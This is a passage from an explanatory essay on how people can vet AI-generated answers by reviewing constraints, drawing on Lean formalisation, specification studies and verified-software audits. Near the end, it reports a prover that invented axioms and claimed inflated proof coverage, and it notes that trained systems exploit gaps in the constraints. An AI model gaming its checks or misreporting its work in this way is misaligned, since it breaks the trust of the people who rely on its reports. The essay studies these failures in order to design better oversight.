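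Fakhoury and colleagues also tested TiCoder on hundreds of programming exercises with a simulated user who always knew the right output. On one set of exercises, GPT-4's first suggestion was right 67% of the time without tests and 82% of the time after the simulated user had judged one test. They treat these gains as an upper bound, partly because a real user may be unable to answer some questions in a reasonable time, such as what the 100th prime number is. This limit matters more for harder problems, where most tests might be this hard to judge.

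### Reading the theorem instead of the proof

In mathematics, people can sometimes review a few lines instead of a very long answer. When someone writes a proof in Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step. A reader who trusts the kernel can skip the proof and check only the theorem's statement and the definitions it depends on. The central idea of *Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one* (2026) came from an AI system called AxiomProver. The paper prints and explains the formal statement so that readers can compare it with the original conjecture.

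Reviewing constraints instead of answers can save a lot of time. *LeanMarathon* (2026) mentions an AI agent that needed roughly 4,000 lines of Lean to prove a single conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An answer that long would take so long to read that, by the cost formula, vetting the constraints can save time even with *N* = 1.

In 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The announcement came with a Lean proof. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), OpenAI took the theorem's statement from a public collection run by Google DeepMind and others, and changed only technical details such as notation and imports. Experts had already vetted the statement. The collection requires people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics to review every contribution.

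This is better evidence than most software studies offer about what people can do when an answer is beyond them. The reviewers approved a statement of a famous open problem that none of them could solve, and a machine then checked a solution from OpenAI's system against that statement. Because the reviewers had approved the statement in advance, the system couldn't choose an easier one.

AI systems sometimes write the formal statement as well as the proof. For *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026), the researchers gave AxiomProver a description of the conjecture in ordinary mathematical language and told it to state and prove the conjecture in Lean. The proof establishes the conjecture only if the Lean statement expresses it correctly, so readers have to compare that statement with the original description.

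Formal checking can also find errors that informal review misses. Several AI systems reviewed the arguments in *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) before GPT-5.6-Sol formalised nearly all of the paper in Lean. On the second day of an eight-day run, the formalisation exposed gaps in two cases that the reviews had missed, and the model repaired them. The missed gaps show a weakness in AI reviewers, not necessarily in human ones, but people also miss such gaps. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem for 11 years.

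### Statements that experts got wrong

The kernel can't detect when a statement doesn't mean what its author intended, and experts often write or approve such statements. *ReForm* (2025) reports errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written statements in miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems in Lean, and in 38.5% of those in ProofNet, a set of university exercises.

The reviewers who look for these errors also make mistakes. The *ReForm* project had experts label formal statements as faithful or unfaithful to their sources, and published the results as a benchmark called ConsistencyCheck. Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026) rechecked 300 of these labels in *Fyan*. They judged 56 of the 150 statements labeled faithful to be unfaithful, and confirmed all 150 of the unfaithful labels. They may have applied a stricter standard than the original experts, but if their labels are right,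 every mistake they found was an unfaithful statement that the experts had accepted.

Zhao and colleagues explain that mistakenly dropping an assumption from a theorem makes it stronger, while dropping part of its conclusion makes it weaker.

| Change to the statement | Effect | What happens when a system tries to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| An assumption is missing, but the theorem is still true | Stronger than intended | A proof also establishes the intended theorem |
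| An assumption is missing, and the theorem is now false | Too strong | Every attempt fails |
| Part of the conclusion is missing | Too weak | A proof may succeed without establishing the intended theorem |

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found errors in five widely used benchmarks. One problem requires a proof of an inequality and the cases in which the two sides are equal. The Lean version leaves out the second part, so a system could get full marks without finding those cases.

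Another example from Ammanamanchi and colleagues shows how hard these judgments can be. A textbook exercise assumes that a vector space is finite-dimensional, and the Lean version drops this assumption. They consider the assumption essential, but the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement. A proof of the Lean version would therefore also solve the exercise.

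Sometimes the Lean version copies a mistake in the source. One problem gives a formula for the whole-number solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy*. With *u* = *y* − 2*x*, the formula is *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. For *n* = 1, it gives *x* = 2 and *u* = 1, so *y* = 5, but then the two sides of the equation are 28 and 40. The source had swapped *x* and *u*. With *x* = 1 and *u* = 2, *y* is 4 and both sides equal 16. A reviewer who only compared the Lean formula with the source would have missed the error, but trying *n* = 1 would have revealed it within minutes.

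Ammanamanchi and colleagues also ran automatic checks on 13 versions of the benchmarks, about 10,000 problems including duplicates. They found 398 defects that a machine could certify, such as false theorems and assumptions that contradict each other. Half the defects were in a single benchmark that stated its problems as axioms, so a system could "prove" a problem by citing the problem itself. Language models could find subtler errors but raised many false alarms. On 92 problems chosen for the test, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

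False statements tend to be discovered because nobody can prove them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two AI provers 20 unprovable problems, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of statistical learning theory, had three faulty statements that survived several rounds of checking by an AI agent. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites of the proofs, until a person constructed counterexamples. The project recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and again if attempts keep failing.

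A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because the proof succeeds. Zhao and colleagues note that in a large project, other theorems may then build on it, and no later step checks it again. Their tool therefore allows many false alarms so that it misses fewer errors, since a false alarm only requires another revision.

A suspiciously easy proof may be the only warning that a formal statement differs from the intended problem. Aristotle, an AI prover, solved a formal version of Erdős Problem 124. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that this version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and that nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. *Formal Conjectures* mentions a different defect, an unintended extra assumption that Aristotle's proof did not use.

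Despite mandatory review, contributors to that collection have had to fix 291 wrong statements, equal to about 4% of the current 7,559. Nobody knows how many errors remain. In at least 83% of these cases, the source was accurate and explicit, and the mistake came from translating it into Lean. The maintainers have experts read each statement, ask for simple test theorems for new definitions, and regularly have AI systems try to prove or disprove the conjectures. People then inspect the results, which mostly reveal faulty statements.

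### Where each kind of review has the advantage

Constraints are easier to review than answers when the answers are very long or numerous, provided that reviewers can see why each constraint must hold. Reviewing constraints works especially well for theorem statements, because once the right statement is proved, there is nothing else to check. In other fields, most constraints cover only part of what makes an answer right.

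Reviewing answers is better than reviewing constraints when the answers are few and short and people can recognise mistakes on sight, or when false alarms take up most of the time that the constraints save. The two can be combined, as in TiCoder, where people vet a few tests and then read the remaining answers.

No experiment found so far has tested people reviewing answers to problems they couldn't solve themselves. TiCoder's participants could have solved their tasks. The reviewers of open conjectures could not, but nobody has compared them with similar experts who read the proofs instead. A fair test would use problems that the participants can't solve but whose answers the researchers know. Some participants would judge proposed answers directly and others would review constraints, and the researchers would count how many wrong answers each group accepted and how many right ones it rejected.

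## Why do vetted constraints leave things out, and how can the gaps be found?

A reviewer can judge every candidate constraint correctly and still end up with a set that lets wrong answers through. Soundness can be checked one constraint at a time, because the set rejects a right answer only if one of its constraints does. Completeness depends on the whole set, because every wrong answer has to violate at least one constraint.

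In symbols, let *R* be the set of right answers to a question and *A*ᵢ the set of answers that meet constraint number *i*. With *n* constraints, the machine accepts the answers that meet all of them:

*A* = *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ

If every constraint is sound, *A* contains all of *R*. Another sound constraint either removes wrong answers from *A* or leaves it unchanged, but nothing guarantees that *A* ever shrinks to *R*.

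Suppose a program has to sort [3, 1, 2]. Of the 1,000 possible lists of three whole numbers from 1 to 10, only one is correct. The table shows how many the machine would still accept after a person approves each new constraint.

| Constraint added | Outputs that still pass |
|---|---|
| None yet | 1,000 |
| No element is larger than the one after it | 220 |
| The first element is no larger than the last | 220 |
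| Every element of the output is in the input | 10 |
| The output has the same sum as the input | 2 |
| The output has the same elements as the input, each the same number of times | 1 |

A specification that requires a list to be in order but not to contain the right elements accepts 219 wrong outputs, including [7, 8, 9]. The constraint on the first and last elements is true, and a reviewer should accept it, but it rules out nothing that the previous constraint doesn't. Even with four true constraints, [2, 2, 2] still passes, so the number of accepted constraints is a poor guide to how much they rule out.

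The blog post *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* asks how anyone can know that they have specified "enough", and uses encryption as an example. Programmers might prove that a device produces the right output for every input, but it could still be insecure because, as Paul Kocher discovered, the time or power it uses can reveal information about its secret key. Specifying the outputs cannot rule this out. The people who built such devices had not expected the problem, so they had no reason to write a constraint on timing.

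### Reviewers judge the list in front of them

A person vetting a list of candidates has to notice what isn't on it. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how well people do this. They used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the things that can go wrong into branches. Theirs was for a car that fails to start. Depending on the version, it had between four and eight branches. Most named a type of cause, such as a weak battery or a faulty fuel system, and one was a catch-all called "all other problems".

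When the researchers removed major branches, people should have raised their estimate for "all other problems" to cover the missing causes. Experienced garage mechanics raised it by only about half as much as they should have. For example, if the missing branches caused 40 of every 100 breakdowns, the mechanics would have added about 20 to "all other problems". College students were also insensitive to the omissions.

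People also judged a branch to be more important when they saw it split into two. Similarly, a list of constraints may seem more thorough than it is if it states the same requirement in several ways.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, considered several explanations for the effect, including that the missing causes don't come to mind and that people trust whoever drew the tree. If reviewers simply don't think of what's missing, it might help to have them write down their own constraints before they see the model's. A warning that the list may be incomplete might help more if the problem is trust.

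Constraint reviewers have two disadvantages compared with the mechanics. Their list usually has no entry for "all other properties" to remind them that something could be missing. The mechanics had also seen many cars that would not start, while nobody has comparable experience of wrong answers to an unsolved question.

### Proposers favour obvious properties

In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (March 2026), Hillel Wayne, a formal specification consultant, argues that models often don't propose the constraints that matter most. When they don't, reviewers have more to notice themselves. Wayne looked at what happens when beginners have a model write their specifications. About 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub now contain the word "Claude".

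One of Wayne's examples is an Alloy specification for a system that shares data about security threats. It defines a rule for importing a snapshot of data: the policy must permit unsigned imports, or the snapshot must be signed. The model then wrote two assertions to check:

- If the policy forbids unsigned imports and the snapshot is unsigned, the system does not allow the import.
- If the snapshot is signed, the system allows the import.

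Both assertions follow from the definition, so they are vacuous. A reviewer who asks only whether they are true has to accept them. The specification gives each snapshot a "signed" label and a set of signatures, but no constraint connects the two. The rule would therefore allow a snapshot that has the label but no signatures. The specification also fails to compile, so its author evidently never ran it.

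A TLA+ specification from the same project has a similar flaw. One step both records that the program has detected a dangerous input and sets its decision to "block". The property to check is that the decision is "block" whenever the program has detected such an input. Checking it mainly confirms that the step includes both updates.

Wayne calls such properties "obvious". They fail when someone has left out a condition or forgotten to update a variable. The "subtle" properties that make formal methods worthwhile fail because of timing, chance or a mistake whose effects appear several steps later. In one specification by an engineer who already knew the field, a model did produce a subtle property, which requires that a read never return older data than any earlier write had committed. Wayne can't tell whether this was due to the engineer's skill or to the complete specification that already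 existed in another language. Wayne and a client also couldn't get Claude to write a good property about something that must eventually happen, even with explicit instructions.

These are examples rather than measurements, and Wayne warned that they might be out of date by June 2026. Sosso and colleagues counted errors in the specifications that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for 161 short exercises. Nearly all the errors concerned meaning rather than notation, and most were missing constraints. Written guidelines cut faulty specifications from ten to two, but the errors came back when the researchers asked for several readings of each exercise. Good instructions can therefore prevent many omissions on simple tasks, but on a hard problem someone would first have to know what the instructions should mention.

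### Filters and reviewers remove strong constraints

Automatic filters make the problem worse because they favour weak constraints. If one constraint is stricter than another, any test output that violates the looser one also violates the stricter one. A filter that discards every candidate the tests contradict can therefore keep the looser constraint and drop the stricter one, but never the reverse. Rewarding candidates for passing a verifier has a similar effect, which is why so few of Houdini's verified specifications could reject a wrong output. Mutant-based scores reward stricter constraints, but only for the kinds of error that the mutants imitate.

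Reviewers then reject some of the true constraints that remain. The Python programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment accepted 74% of true postconditions. If a complete specification needs five constraints, and a reviewer accepts each independently with that probability, the reviewer will accept all five only 22% of the time (0.74⁵). Losing a constraint matters less when others catch the same error, but no one can count on that overlap for subtle errors.

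### When the check shares the system's mistake

A model that proposes constraints may also make the same mistake about a problem as the system that answers it. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) found such a case in the payment software of Dubray's own restaurant. Claude models both wrote and audited the software, which has to keep the till, the card terminal and the payment company Finix in agreement.

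For the audit, the models described the payment process in TLA+ and used a model checker to look for states that should never occur, such as a charge with no record at the till. The audit found seven gaps in how the software handled failures. In the most serious one, staff cancel a sale while the charge request is still on its way to Finix. The till shows the sale as cancelled, but the customer can still tap a card and pay, and the till has no record it could use to find the charge later.

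The audit missed another fault because its test environment contained the same mistake as the software. When the till repeats a request, Finix replies with an error that identifies the original charge. The software looked for the identifier in one field of the reply, and the audit's emulator, a program that imitates Finix, put it in that field. A single request to Finix's own test service showed that the identifier is somewhere else. The code for recovering from repeated requests would therefore never have worked with the real service. The consequences were fairly mild, because a more general safeguard recorded the doubtful sales for a later check.

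More tests with the emulator would never have revealed this, and asking the same model again may not help either. In another part of the study, Dubray had seven models derive specifications from the payment code. The till must refuse a card payment if the bank approves less than the full amount, but the largest Mistral model left out this rule in all five of its JavaScript attempts, and again in TLA+. Claude Fable 5 included it every time. The comparison may favour Claude, since Claude models had written the code, but it shows that a different model can supply a constraint that the first one repeatedly misses.

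Some constraints were not in the code, so no model could have found them there. An early version of the repair refunded certain payments automatically. Employees at the restaurant have no individual permission to give refunds, so this would in effect have let all of them give refunds through the till. The owner had to point this out, and the final version leaves refunds to a person with access to Finix's website.

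### Why a system under pressure finds the gaps

These causes all tend to remove constraints that are subtle, strict or outside the proposer's experience. The same kinds of wrong answer therefore keep getting through, and a system that retries until it passes will find them.

Let *r* be the share of a system's attempts that are right and *m* the share of its wrong attempts that the constraints miss. If the constraints are sound and the system tries until one attempt passes, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

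(1 − *r*)*m* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*m*)

The table gives this share for constraints that catch 99% of wrong attempts, so that *m* is 1%.

| Attempts that are right | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

The constraints are equally good in every row. Hardly any wrong answers reach the user on easy questions, but when the system nearly always gets a question wrong, most of the answers accepted can be errors. A test on ordinary software, where models usually succeed, can therefore make a set of constraints look much safer than it would be on an unsolved problem.

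Training can also raise *m*. A system rewarded for every answer that passes learns to repeat whatever passed before, and an answer that exploits a gap in the constraints is often easier to find than the right one, as when a system returns an empty list instead of sorting the input.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes an early version of CryptoProver, a system that writes proofs for cryptographic code. The rules against cheating were only in its prompt. The system reported that it had proved 97.1% of a library that the messaging app Signal uses, but an audit found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the system had invented and that another five had broken other parts of the library. The developers moved the rules into automatic checks. The gap was in the procedure for accepting proofs, and the audit exposed it because experts could tell what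 a legitimate proof looks like.

### Gaps in software with proofs

Bugs in formally verified software give some idea of how often experts leave gaps. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems that keep copies of data on several servers. They found 16, none of them in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the proved parts to networks and disks, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications.

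One of the specification bugs was in a system called IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver the same request twice, and a server should carry it out only once. Otherwise, a request to add 1 to a counter might add 2. IronFleet's code handled duplicate requests correctly, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the verifier accepted the result. The developers replied that they had known about this and that their definition of correct behaviour did not include the protection. Anyone who relied on the proof would have needed to know which definition the developers were using.

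The other was in an example program for uploading photos. The program was supposed to check that whenever a post read "Uploaded", the photo was there too. Instead, it checked that the post was not empty, which is always true of a post that reads "Uploaded". People wrote this specification long before language models could write one, and it was as vacuous as the ones Wayne collected.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries that their developer, Cryspen, presents as formally verified. Nine were in code without proofs, including one that caused decryption failures in Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs themselves, such as a wrong constant and a missing step in a calculation. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* points out that the company documents which properties of each part it has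 proved, and that the work is unfinished. That documentation helps only users who read it and work out what the proofs do not cover.

The second case is lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original, for any data under a gigabyte. On its own, this theorem would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged in both directions. It also doesn't cover files made by other programs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test in which Claude ran the program more than 105 million times on unusual inputs. Claude found no memory errors in the program's verified code. But a small file that falsely declared an enormous size crashed the program, because no theorem covered the code that reads the declared size. Claude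 also found a serious bug in Lean's supporting software, whose correctness every Lean proof assumes.

Proofs of a program's parts can also leave its overall behaviour unproved. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) examines proofs that an AI agent wrote for a C library. All six proof files passed when the researchers rebuilt them from scratch, but the agent had not proved any theorem connecting the parts to the behaviour of the whole library.

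In these cases, formal proof worked well on the properties people had specified. Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs in reports on similar unverified systems. People found the gaps by running the software, reading the specification skeptically, or knowing what the result should be.

### Searching for a wrong answer that passes

One way to find a gap is to search for an answer that meets every constraint but is wrong. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of a program and reruns the verifier. If the program still passes, the specification may not require whatever that code did. For three functions in IronFleet, the tool took an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to disable the protection against duplicate requests without causing verification to fail, and someone still had to recognise that the missing behaviour mattered.

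The method also works on constraints that a program generates. *Lie to Me* (2026) presents LieZZ, which tests tools for zero-knowledge proofs. These proofs let someone show that they carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. The tools translate a program into constraints, which should accept only values that the program could produce. LieZZ tests the constraints with false values, for instance by switching partway from the values of one run to those of another. Most of the bugs it exposed this way came from missing constraints, and only a few from wrong ones.

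LieZZ can check that its values are false because the original program defines the right ones. When nobody knows the right answer, a search can still find two accepted answers that contradict each other, or an answer that anyone would reject, such as a timetable without lessons. A second AI system could run this search and earn a reward for every absurd answer that passes. This would close the crudest gaps first, which are also the ones that a system in training is likely to find early. It would do little about wrong answers that look plausible, because nobody could confirm that the search had found one.

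People looking for gaps can also work through possible failures systematically. Dubray's audit covered what would happen if each message between the till and Finix were lost, duplicated, out of date or answered with an error, or if there were a crash between any two steps. This revealed three kinds of failure that the first model of the payment process had left out, and adding each one exposed new problems. For example, the first model covered only one attempt at a payment, so it could not represent a customer being charged twice. A model with two attempts showed how this could happen. Arranging messages and failures in a grid lets people see which cases they haven't yet considered, which a list of finished candidates does not.

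*Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* compares the process to a ratchet. Each wrong answer someone finds leads to a new constraint, which the machine enforces from then on. The gaps can therefore only shrink, as long as the new constraints are sound. But a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no gaps remain, particularly if the searcher has the same blind spots as the proposer.

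### Estimating what two proposers missed

Two independent proposers will find more constraints than either would alone, and the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many both have missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many are marked.

Suppose the first proposer produces 20 valid constraints and the second 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second proposer found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the valid constraints there are, then its 15 are 60% of the total:

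estimated total = 20 × 15 / 12 = 25

Together, the two have found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23, so about two constraints seem to be missing.

The calculation assumes that a constraint on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This assumption fails when both proposers favour obvious properties. The next table shows how 40 valid constraints, half obvious and half subtle, could produce the same two lists.

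| | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid constraints | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| On the first list | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| On the second list | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| On both lists | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| On neither list | 1 | 16 | 17 |

Within each column, the overlap is about what chance would produce (18 × 13 / 20 is 11.7, and 2 × 2 / 20 is 0.2). The estimate is still 25, but 17 constraints are missing instead of two, and 16 of them are subtle. The reviewers see only the lists, which look the same in both situations. A constraint that neither proposer could think of has no effect on the numbers.

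Sorting the constraints by type before counting can warn reviewers that some are missing. For the obvious ones, the estimate is 18 × 13 / 12, or 19.5, which is close to the truth. The lists share no subtle constraints, so for those the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. Finding four subtle constraints with no overlap suggests that there may be many more.

The estimate can also be too high. If one proposer is good at arithmetic and the other at timing, their lists overlap less than chance would predict. Reviewers can also undercount the overlap by failing to notice that two differently worded constraints are equivalent. Overlooking two of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 25 to 30. Even an accurate count would not show how much damage the gaps do. In the sorting example, leaving out the constraint on the first and last elements makes no difference, while leaving out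 the one on the contents of the list can let hundreds of wrong outputs through.

It is hard to make proposers independent. *SPECA* (2026), which examines the programs that run the Ethereum network, hypothesizes that separate teams will introduce the same bugs if they rely on similar language models. The source material can also be flawed. *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026) traces many bugs in RPKI software, which helps secure the routing of internet traffic, to ambiguities, contradictions and omissions in the published standards. Two proposers that read the same standard could both inherit its gaps, even if one were human.

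Models from different companies seem to differ in how strict their specifications are. In Sosso and colleagues' first run, the models sometimes read an exercise in a defensible way that differed from the published specification. In those cases, Claude's version was stricter 15 times and looser once, while GPT-5.4's was stricter four times and looser 12 times. Using both models would probably produce more varied candidates than asking either one twice. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that people who did not write a specification should write the tests for it. A proposer that works from different material, such as records of past failures or staff experience, might add still more variety.

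### Auditing a sample of answers

An audit can reveal gaps without anyone having to guess which constraint is missing. Auditors draw a random sample of the accepted answers and judge them without relying on the constraints. If a share *w* of the accepted answers is wrong, a sample of *n* will include at least one wrong answer with probability 1 − (1 − *w*)ⁿ.

| Answers in the sample | 10% are wrong | 1% are wrong | 0.1% are wrong |
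|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 96% | 26% | 3% |
| 100 | over 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | over 99% | 95% | 26% |

If auditors find no errors in *n* answers, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3/*n* of the accepted answers are wrong. For a sample of 300, that limit is 1%. This assumes that the auditors recognise every wrong answer. If 1% of answers are wrong, auditors who recognise every error have a 63% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100. If they overlook 30% of errors, that chance falls to 50%.

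Each wrong answer also shows which constraint to look for. Once people have vetted that constraint, the machine can apply it to all the answers it has already accepted. Auditors then need a new sample, because the old one can no longer show whether other gaps remain.

When people cannot judge a system's answers, auditors can test it on problems whose solutions they know and the system does not. They can also compare its answers with the outside world, as Dubray did with a single request to Finix, or as forecasters do once an event happens. A third option is to check a few answers far more thoroughly than they could check all of them, by repeating an experiment or having several teams redo the work.

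Problems with known solutions are usually easier than the ones people care about, and some gaps appear only on the harder problems. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved free of run-time errors. The software included FrodoKEM, a method for exchanging secret keys that comes in several sizes. One FrodoKEM routine packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. Every proof about run-time errors still succeeded, and so did the tests with known answers for the smallest size. The error was found only because there were also published answers for the larger sizes.
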